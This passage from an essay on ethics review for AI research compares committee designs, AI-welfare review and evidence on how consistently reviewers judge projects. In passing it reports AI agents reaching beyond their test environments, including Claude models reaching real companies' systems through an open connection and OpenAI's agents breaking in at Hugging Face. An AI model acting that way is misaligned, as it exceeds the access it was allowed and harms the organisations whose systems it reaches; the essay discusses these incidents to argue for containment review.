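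| Sahoo and colleagues | Experts, ethicists and affected communities with equal power | Credible military use, surveillance of marginalised groups, or breaches of international law | Not specified | Veto over transfer and deployment | Not estimated |
| Basl and Schwitzgebel | AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and community members | Cutting-edge AI research | Not specified | Weigh risks against benefits, like animal research committees | Not estimated |

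### Reforming existing committees

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its recommendations on published research, workshops with 42 people in May 2021 and eight interviews. It suggests spreading review over a project's life. Researchers would first assess the project themselves, and the committee would review it before development. Risky projects would go back to the committee before publication. Two or three years later, the committee would check a sample of difficult cases to see who had used the work and whether the expected harms had happened. The last step is the most useful addition, because committees seldom find out whether their predictions were right.

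The institute admits that only institutions prepared to spend money on ethics could do all this. It also leaves the criteria for closer review fairly open. A project might qualify because it is risky, because its researchers lack training, or because no partner institution has reviewed it. Committees would still have to decide what counts as risky.

One workshop participant described a cheaper way to train a model that detects images, a case almost identical to the training method, and said the social effects of such work were hard to consider. An impact statement would not make this much easier. Participants also wanted committees to ask whether a project's aims justified the computing it used, but no framework for this existed until Gold and Purves proposed one.

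Brenneis, in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), also gives ethics committees a central role in judging misuse. He adds checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before starting.

### A biosafety committee for AI

Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups by how much they might interfere with people's decisions and welfare, and by whether anyone could correct the damage. Group 1 includes software that adapts a game to its player. Group 2 includes autocorrect, which may weaken people's spelling, and diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it. Group 3 covers systems that form emotional bonds with people, and Group 4 covers superintelligent systems that copy themselves beyond human control. A parallel scale for autonomous machines runs from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoid robots.

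Researchers would notify the local committee before starting Group 1 work and get its approval for Group 2. Groups 3 and 4 would generally also involve a federal committee, which Congress would have to create. Classroom demonstrations on isolated computers would be exempt. A public register, like those for clinical trials, would list the projects. In response to concerns about trade secrets, Jordan points out that drug companies already register their trials.

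The groups are outdated because they classify systems mainly by their effects on human minds, and an agent that breaks into computers has no obvious place among them. The flaw-finding agent would still reach the federal committee, because Jordan wants that committee to handle research that others could turn into a weapon. The face data set might go there too, since surveillance systems count as dual-use research in this design. The training method would probably need only a notification.

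The application form remains much more relevant. It would require researchers to describe the system's network access and their cybersecurity measures. Answering these questions might have revealed the open connection through which Claude models reached real companies' systems in 2026.

### Advice instead of approval

The National Academies compare their proposed advisers to the statistics consultants whom many universities employ. A researcher could bring them an idea early, while large changes are still easy to make. Getting advice takes little time and is not threatening, but the researchers who most need it may never ask.

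Funders would handle the compulsory part of the plan. Applicants would discuss ethical and social effects throughout the proposal, because a separate section might make these effects look like an afterthought. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review instead requires a separate statement. Stanford's approach seems better for enforcement, because reviewers can send back a weak statement more easily than scattered remarks.

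Funded researchers would also report problems that arose during the work. The National Academies recognised that younger researchers might fear losing future grants if they reported problems, and asked funders to respond with guidance rather than judgement. They acknowledged that there is "little if any empirical data" on whether the plan's measures work, and asked funders to evaluate them after about five years.

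### A veto over use

Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics reviews produce many documents, but nobody has the authority to stop the military from using the research. The committees they propose would have a veto and would act only on triggers fixed in advance. Researchers could appeal, and those who objected to a project would be protected from retaliation. Universities could write the veto into their contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

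They support the case with a simple model. In a chain of *n* organisations, each holds 1/*n* of the responsibility, and the chance that they coordinate is α<sup>*n*−1</sup>, where α is the chance for each additional organisation. The enforceable share of responsibility is therefore α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*. This is about 13% with their default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, but they set it at 100% when there is a veto. In their similar treatment of competition, organisations that respond to one another's choices settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a veto, and at whatever level the rule requires with one. The model describes the problem clearly, but it assumes that a veto works, so it cannot be evidence that one would.

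The veto covers transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication". The group with the training method could therefore publish it freely. The committee could refuse to give the face data set to a police force, unless the researchers had already put it online.

### When the AI might be the subject

Jordan wanted one committee member to speak for AI systems as they became more capable, much as vets and animal advocates speak for laboratory animals. Basl and Schwitzgebel proposed whole committees for this purpose in an essay republished by Big Think. They expected researchers to build AI about as sophisticated as a mouse or a dog before building anything like a person. Committees already check that researchers do not make such animals suffer needlessly. If an AI could suffer, it would deserve similar care, but nobody was checking AI research for this. In Northeastern University's *Does artificial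 intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, Basl described the "nightmare scenario" as creating a conscious machine and hurting it without knowing.

In the version published by The Next Web (2019), they wrote that they wanted to act early because people and animals had gained protection only after serious abuses. They expected the committees to approve all the AI research of the time, so the immediate burden would have been mostly paperwork.

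It is difficult to tell which systems qualify for protection. On what Basl and Schwitzgebel call liberal views, consciousness needs only the right kind of information processing, such as a flexible model of oneself among other objects, guided attention and long-term planning. On conservative views, it may need something very like a mammal's brain. A committee that adopted a liberal view might protect existing systems, while one that adopted a conservative view might never find a system that qualifies.

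One concern in 2019 was a machine that, like a mouse, could not report its pain. Language models pose nearly the opposite problem. They learned from human writing and can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any, so their descriptions are weak evidence that they feel anything.

Gary Comstock, an animal ethicist, applies another test in *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He lists five capacities of animals such as dogs and pigs: a unified point of view, short-range memory and anticipation, concepts, causal reasoning, and sentience. He thinks Claude, Anthropic's model, has the first four but lacks sentience, because pain is a signal about a body that can be injured and Claude has no such body to regulate. He therefore concludes that Claude doesn't need a review board yet.

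Comstock calls his view of sentience a "considered hunch", which is a weak reason for having no committee at all. He also notes that bioethicists have always had to act before settling the metaphysics. He suggests that a sentient AI would probably surpass us, and so would not be the kind of vulnerable subject that boards protect. But a laboratory can copy, alter or switch off even a very clever system, which makes it vulnerable in the relevant sense.

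*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports an experiment on AI welfare in which researchers subjected a model to harsh and belittling criticism to see how its behaviour would change. They found no established standard for how much was tolerable, so they chose a level themselves after running pilot tests, which might also have hurt the model if it could suffer. They took the risk seriously, but they were judging their own work, which is the arrangement ethics committees were meant to replace.

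*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats both IRBs and animal committees as partial models for oversight, with precautions proportionate to the likelihood and severity of harm. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) adds that a committee could ask whether the system's rights would be more like a person's or an animal's, whether it could consent, and whether a simpler system would do for the experiment. The last question matches a rule of animal research that scientists should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and refine their methods to reduce suffering.

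Animal committees, however, have vets who can recognise and relieve pain, which nobody can yet do for a language model. A committee could require a good reason for an experiment and fewer runs, but it couldn't tell whether these conditions had helped. Too much caution can also do harm, and Schwitzgebel has since considered the worry that concern for other possible minds might come at people's expense (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*). For now, the best case is for a small committee that reviews only experiments designed to distress a model. Reviewing all AI research on these grounds would be hard to justify.

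### Delay and displacement

Any committee that must approve work will delay some of it. Participants in the Oxford workshop described by Kerasidou and colleagues pointed out that the best AI technique for a study may change between approval and the start of work. Several rounds of review could make this worse. The best way to limit delays is to sort projects so that most never wait, as Jordan does with notifications and exemptions. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops suggested keeping formal review for the beginning and end of a project, with informal advice in between. But quick sorting needs clear categories, which AI research does not yet have.

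Review could also push work into companies or other countries. Sahoo and colleagues describe how an institution that refuses military money loses out to a less cautious competitor. How much this matters depends on the harm. A university that seals its test environment prevents an escape from it whatever companies do, but withholding a training method achieves little if a company publishes an equivalent one. Containment rules are therefore worth having even at a single institution, while limits on publishing results need wide agreement or a law that also covers companies.

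### Committees that protect the institution

A committee may worry more about its employer's reputation than about harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard this complaint about companies and cites research that found that university committees also try to avoid embarrassment. It reports that a Google researcher lost their job after the company told them they could not publish a paper critical of large language models.

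The institute proposes that companies publish their review criteria and the numbers of studies they approve, change and reject, and that they appoint outsiders to their review committees. In 2022 it could not find a corporate AI laboratory that had published its policies and criteria. Companies object that publishing this information would reveal their research plans. Details of individual projects might do so, but a yearly count of rejections would reveal very little to a competitor. The counts would not prove that a committee was independent, but a company that never rejected a study would have to explain why.

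### Academic freedom

A committee that can refuse research because of its effects on society can also decide what people may study, which is probably the worry behind the American clause on long-range effects. Members' politics would influence their guesses about those effects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's participants disagreed sharply about whether committees should have this power. Some feared that committees would police harms that had not happened, and wanted them to require an impact statement without judging its contents. Others thought some statements would reveal risks so large that a committee should be able to refuse the research.

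The present system is also controversial. Ethics committees have approved projects that claimed to recognise criminals or gay people from images. Critics compare such work to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. But several participants said committees might see judging "good science" as outside their remit.

Most of the designs include some protection for researchers. Jordan would not let the committee criticise methods or rule on the overall value of AI research. The National Academies give their in-house advisers no power to refuse. Sahoo and colleagues exempt inquiry from their veto, but they also want communities to be able to block projects when funders decide on research that shapes military settings. They want communities to direct resources towards peace as well. These powers would influence which subjects people study. Singling out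 military research is not neutral either, since many people consider defence research legitimate.

The best reply to the objection is that freedom to choose a question does not include freedom to use any method. A biologist may study a dangerous microbe, but not in an ordinary laboratory. Likewise, a committee can require a team to seal its test environment, or to vet the people who download its data, without forbidding the subject. Academic freedom also does not include a right to public money. Hecht and colleagues relied on a similar distinction when they proposed publishing harmful research but scrutinising grant applications for it.

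This answers the objection fairly well for conduct harm but less well for downstream harm, where the only effective measure may be to refuse the project or keep the result secret. In those cases, a committee should probably be able to refuse only for a short list of outcomes fixed beforehand, with an appeal to people outside the institution. The objection is also weaker in companies, where managers already decide what researchers may study and publish.

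### What institutions have tried

Institutions have tried parts of the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan. The institute's example of public membership is SAIL, a Welsh health databank where a panel that includes members of the public reviews requests for access. By 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had introduced continuous ethics review or was about to, but nobody had studied how such review worked in practice. Oxford's central ethics committee read the Ada Lovelace report before planning its panel of advisers and register of AI studies. Stanford's ESR, which the report cites as a model for impact statements, is the only one of these with published evidence about its effect on researchers.

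The National Academies' plan led to a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium (2023), with ideas for how research institutions could carry it out. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the Academies' study, has not yet added the CHIPS and Science Act's related requirement to its instructions for applicants.

Nobody appears to have set up the committees proposed by Sahoo and colleagues or by Basl and Schwitzgebel, or, at least in the United States, those proposed by Jordan. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), which published Jordan's design, later won a grant to develop ethics review for researchers who want access to company data, with Jordan's cooperation, according to FPF. That project covers only a small part of the remit Jordan proposed.

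China's system is much closer to Jordan's design, with the same minimum of seven members and a second review for listed research, though there is no sign that its drafters used that design. If the Chinese government published the committees' decisions, they would provide the first real test of a design like Jordan's.

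## How well reviewers agree and foresee harm

Any committee that could refuse a project over its effects on society would depend on its members' ability to judge those effects. The best sceptical argument is that nobody has this ability. It runs as follows:

1. To judge downstream harm, reviewers have to foresee what other people will do with the results.
2. They cannot foresee this while the project is still easy to change.
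3. A verdict deserves enforcement only if it depends mainly on the project, not on who happened to review it.
4. Different reviewers reach different verdicts on the same project.
5. So a committee that stops projects over downstream harm will stop many harmless ones, miss many harmful ones and treat researchers arbitrarily.

Premise 2 is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it cheaply but do not know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Publication makes the dilemma sharper for research, because the group with the training method can easily keep it private until it publishes but cannot recall it afterwards.

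Premise 3 is reasonable if it isn't read too strictly. Courts and examiners are also inconsistent, and people still accept their decisions. How much reviewers' inconsistency matters depends on how inconsistent they are and on what kind of question.

### One protocol, many committees

Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American IRBs. Boards often reached different decisions on the same multi-site study and interpreted the federal regulations inconsistently. Abbott and Grady also concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well boards protect participants, so the 43 studies don't show which boards were right.

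*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) reports a later, unusually well-controlled British experiment. Twelve research ethics committees received the same protocol, and their members did not know that other committees were reviewing it. The protocol described a real trial, planned for about 4,500 premature babies, that would compare two existing practices: stopping milk feeds during a blood transfusion and continuing them. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out.

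Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. Two of the twelve picked at random would have a 41% chance of disagreeing. A British trial at several hospitals normally goes to one committee, so the researchers would have faced a one-in-four chance of rejection depending only on which committee reviewed their application.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much committees disagree about ordinary studies. The researchers deliberately included four contested methods for making trials cheaper and faster, and declined to remove any of them. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited agreed to take part, and they may not have been typical. The committees also agreed on much of the design. All 12 accepted the use of electronic patient records, and the one committee that objected to the short information sheet changed its mind after an explanation. All three rejections were over opt-out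 consent, which is a question of principle. Both treatments were already in common use, so no committee had to predict a new danger.

*Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a similar experience with an EU-funded study of the genetics of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In three countries, some centres got approval and others did not, and one country let none of its citizens take part. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but local committees interpreted it differently.

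Part of the trouble may be that boards skip the hardest step, which is weighing a study's risks against its benefits. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. Reviewers who do not weigh the familiar risks to patients have had little practice for weighing risks to society.

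### The NeurIPS experiments

The best data on whether AI researchers agree come from NeurIPS, though they concern judgments of scientific quality, not ethics. In 2014 the organisers had two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. The committees made different acceptance decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%).

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They chose 10% of papers at random and gave two copies of each to separate groups of reviewers and chairs. Reviewers did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the two groups disagreed on 203, or 23.0%.

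Much of the agreement between the committees would have occurred by chance. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would agree on most papers because both would reject them. Random decisions would have produced 35.1% disagreement, and the real committees' disagreement was only about a third lower. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, almost the same as in 2014 (49.5%).

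The organisers asked the chairs about the 203 disputed papers and heard back about 99. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But in 24 cases, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. Some authors also put more effort into replying to the friendlier set of reviews, which may have skewed the results.

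### From quality to ethics

How inconsistently reviewers judge a paper's quality is only indirect evidence of how inconsistently they would judge its ethics. A conference ranks papers against one another for limited places, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that committees agreed least about which papers to honour with a talk or special mention. Ethics reviewers could agree more often, because they usually ask whether a project falls below a minimum, and most projects clearly don't. Some ethical faults are also matters of fact, such as the use of a withdrawn data set. But ethics reviewers could also agree less often, because technical reviewers share a training and a literature, and people who review a project's effects on society may share neither.

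In the 2021 experiment, two sets of committees reviewed the same papers. One set flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of less than one paper, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Even so, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

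Agreement was better once a paper reached the ethics reviewers. According to figures in NeurIPS (2021), the two reviewers of a flagged paper disagreed in only about a quarter of cases about whether it had an ethical issue. Reviewers giving each answer at the same rate, but at random, would have disagreed in about 50%. By this measure, the ethics reviewers did somewhat better than the technical committees on acceptance. The comparison slightly favors the ethics reviewers, because both joined the same discussion and may have influenced each other, and because many flags were obvious mistakes. They disagreed more often, in about 35% of cases, about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

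These figures suggest that people notice problems less reliably than they assess them. This favors a committee that sees every project in some category over any system that relies on one person to flag problems.

### Judging proposals

Both NeurIPS experiments used finished papers, but a committee that wants to prevent harm has to judge plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. It tested judgments of research quality, not of danger, so it too is indirect evidence about ethics review.

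Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their differences in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

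Before discussion, the researchers, who were experts in the field, agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time on the 65 of 353 comparisons where they were strongly confident. Discussion therefore helped only where they ended up confident.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs that passed a further filter, which required one researcher to score the two proposals at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other models, including the later Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected by chance. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the two proposals in the opposite order. AI reviewers could speed up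 ethics review, but these results give no reason to expect better judgement from them.

The sample is small, and agreement doesn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. Still, TASTE supports premise 4 better than the IRB studies do, since the researchers were judging uncertain future work in their own field. It also suggests that review bodies could improve agreement by letting reviewers say they don't know and counting only firm opinions. Reviewers agree far more often under those conditions than when they must rule on everything.

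### Do researchers foresee consequences?

Do and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists from several subfields about the unintended consequences of their research. Most thought it important to consider these consequences, but few did. The main obstacles were the lack of any formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and frequent papers. The interviews don't show that researchers are unable to foresee harm, because few had tried. Stanford's panellists, whose job was to foresee harm, often named risks that the applicants had missed.

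Naming a risk is much easier than saying how likely it is. To measure foresight properly, somebody would have to record reviewers' forecasts and compare them with what happened several years later. Nobody appears to have done this for the downstream harm of computing research. It would be difficult because the harm has to be traceable to the project. Investigators might be able to trace harm to the face data set, since companies often disclose which data sets they train on. They probably couldn't trace it to the training method, because a fraudster's model would draw on hundreds of papers.

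The remaining evidence is individual cases, and it is mixed. OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2 but was broadly right about where text generators were heading. The committee that approved the New Zealand X-ray project did not prevent a privacy weakness that appeared only when others worked on the images. There are too few such cases to calculate a success rate, and people tend to remember the striking ones. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for general methods, but its support comes more from the nature of the problem than from measurement.

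### A worked example

Even reviewers who are good at foreseeing harm would delay many harmless projects if harmful ones are rare. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose, as an illustration, that a committee reviews 1,000 projects, of which 10 would cause serious harm. It stops 7 of the 10 harmful projects (a detection rate of 70%) and mistakenly stops 99 of the 990 harmless ones (a false-alarm rate of 10%).

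The committee catches seven of the 10 harmful projects but also stops 99 of the 990 harmless ones. It delays or ends about 14 harmless projects for each harmful one it catches, and only about 7% of the projects it stops are harmful.

If *p* is the share of harmful projects, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, reviewers stop *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*) harmless projects for each harmful one they catch. The table varies one assumption at a time.

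| Assumption, per 1,000 projects | Harmful projects caught | Harmless projects stopped | Harmless stopped per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, 70% detection, 10% false alarms | 7 of 10 | 99 | 14 |
| False alarms fall to 2% | 7 of 10 | 20 | 3 |
| The committee sees only a riskier group, 10% harmful | 70 of 100 | 90 | 1.3 |
| Two reviewers must both object, and err independently | 5 of 10 | 10 | 2 |

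If the sceptics were entirely right, reviewers would flag harmful projects no more often than harmless ones, and the committee would stop 99 harmless projects for every harmful one. The table also shows why sorting projects beforehand matters so much. The reviewers in the third row are no more accurate than those in the first, but they review only projects where harm is more common. Requiring two objections sharply cuts false alarms but also lets half of the harmful projects through. Real reviewers also tend to share blind spots, so a second objection would help less than the table suggests.

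Whether 14 is too many depends on what happens to a stopped project. If the committee asks a question and the team answers within a week, 14 short delays may be worth accepting to prevent one serious harm. If the committee refuses projects outright, the loss is much larger. Catching a project also does not always prevent the harm, because the team may publish elsewhere or somebody else may do the same work, as would happen with the training method. If only one caught project in ten ends up doing less damage, the committee would stop about 140 harmless projects for each harm prevented.

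### Improving a project without predicting its future

Much of what reviewers do is suggest changes, which the sceptical argument overlooks by treating review as a verdict. Some changes are worthwhile whatever happens later. Vetting the people who download the face data set would limit access by stalkers, careless companies and users nobody has thought of, so reviewers need not predict which of these will turn up. Collingridge drew much the same lesson from his dilemma. He argued that because forecasts will often be wrong, people should prefer decisions they can correct later. Reviewers can usually tell whether a step is reversible. For example, a team can stop granting access on request, but it cannot get back files it has posted openly.

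Applicants may also improve a project because they know somebody will read their account of its risks, and most researchers who answered Stanford's survey said the review had influenced their design. But most of the flagged papers that authors resubmitted after ICLR rejected them had unchanged methods. Advice seems to work best when money or permission still depends on it. For the training method, there may also be no change to suggest, so a committee could only allow or refuse the work. The sceptics' case is almost unanswerable there.

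### Harm during the research

Premise 1 concerns downstream harm, so the argument does not apply to conduct harm. A reviewer assessing the flaw-finding agent's test environment examines something that already exists. The team can show which networks the agent can reach, who watches the logs and what happened when somebody tried to break out. Reviewers who disagree can ask for another test, but no test would settle a disagreement about who will use a cheaper training method in five years.

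Mistakes also become apparent sooner, because an AI agent that escapes does so during the project or not at all. Reviewers could therefore learn from a run of cases within a year or two. Biologists overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, but they corrected their estimates within a few years by experimenting on the bacteria, and the rules were loosened.

Predictions of the harm that conducting research might cause are still far from perfect, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face showed. There are no figures on how consistently reviewers judge containment plans. An experiment like the one with the premature babies could measure this, using a dozen security teams and one test environment, and would be cheap to run.

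### What disagreement can reveal

The reasons reviewers disagree are often useful. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work.

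A committee should handle a disagreement according to its cause. A second reading corrects a misreading, and an outside adviser can supply missing knowledge. A disagreement about facts may call for a small pilot study before the full project. Better information will not settle a disagreement about values, so a vote with published reasons is a fair way to decide. The three British committees that rejected the trial of premature babies all had trouble with opt-out consent, which led Gale and colleagues to conclude that committees needed guidance on it. A single committee's review would not have revealed that gap.

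Institutions could routinely measure how often their committees disagree by sending a small random sample of projects to two committees, as NeurIPS did with papers. They would have to do some extra reviewing and be willing to publish the results.
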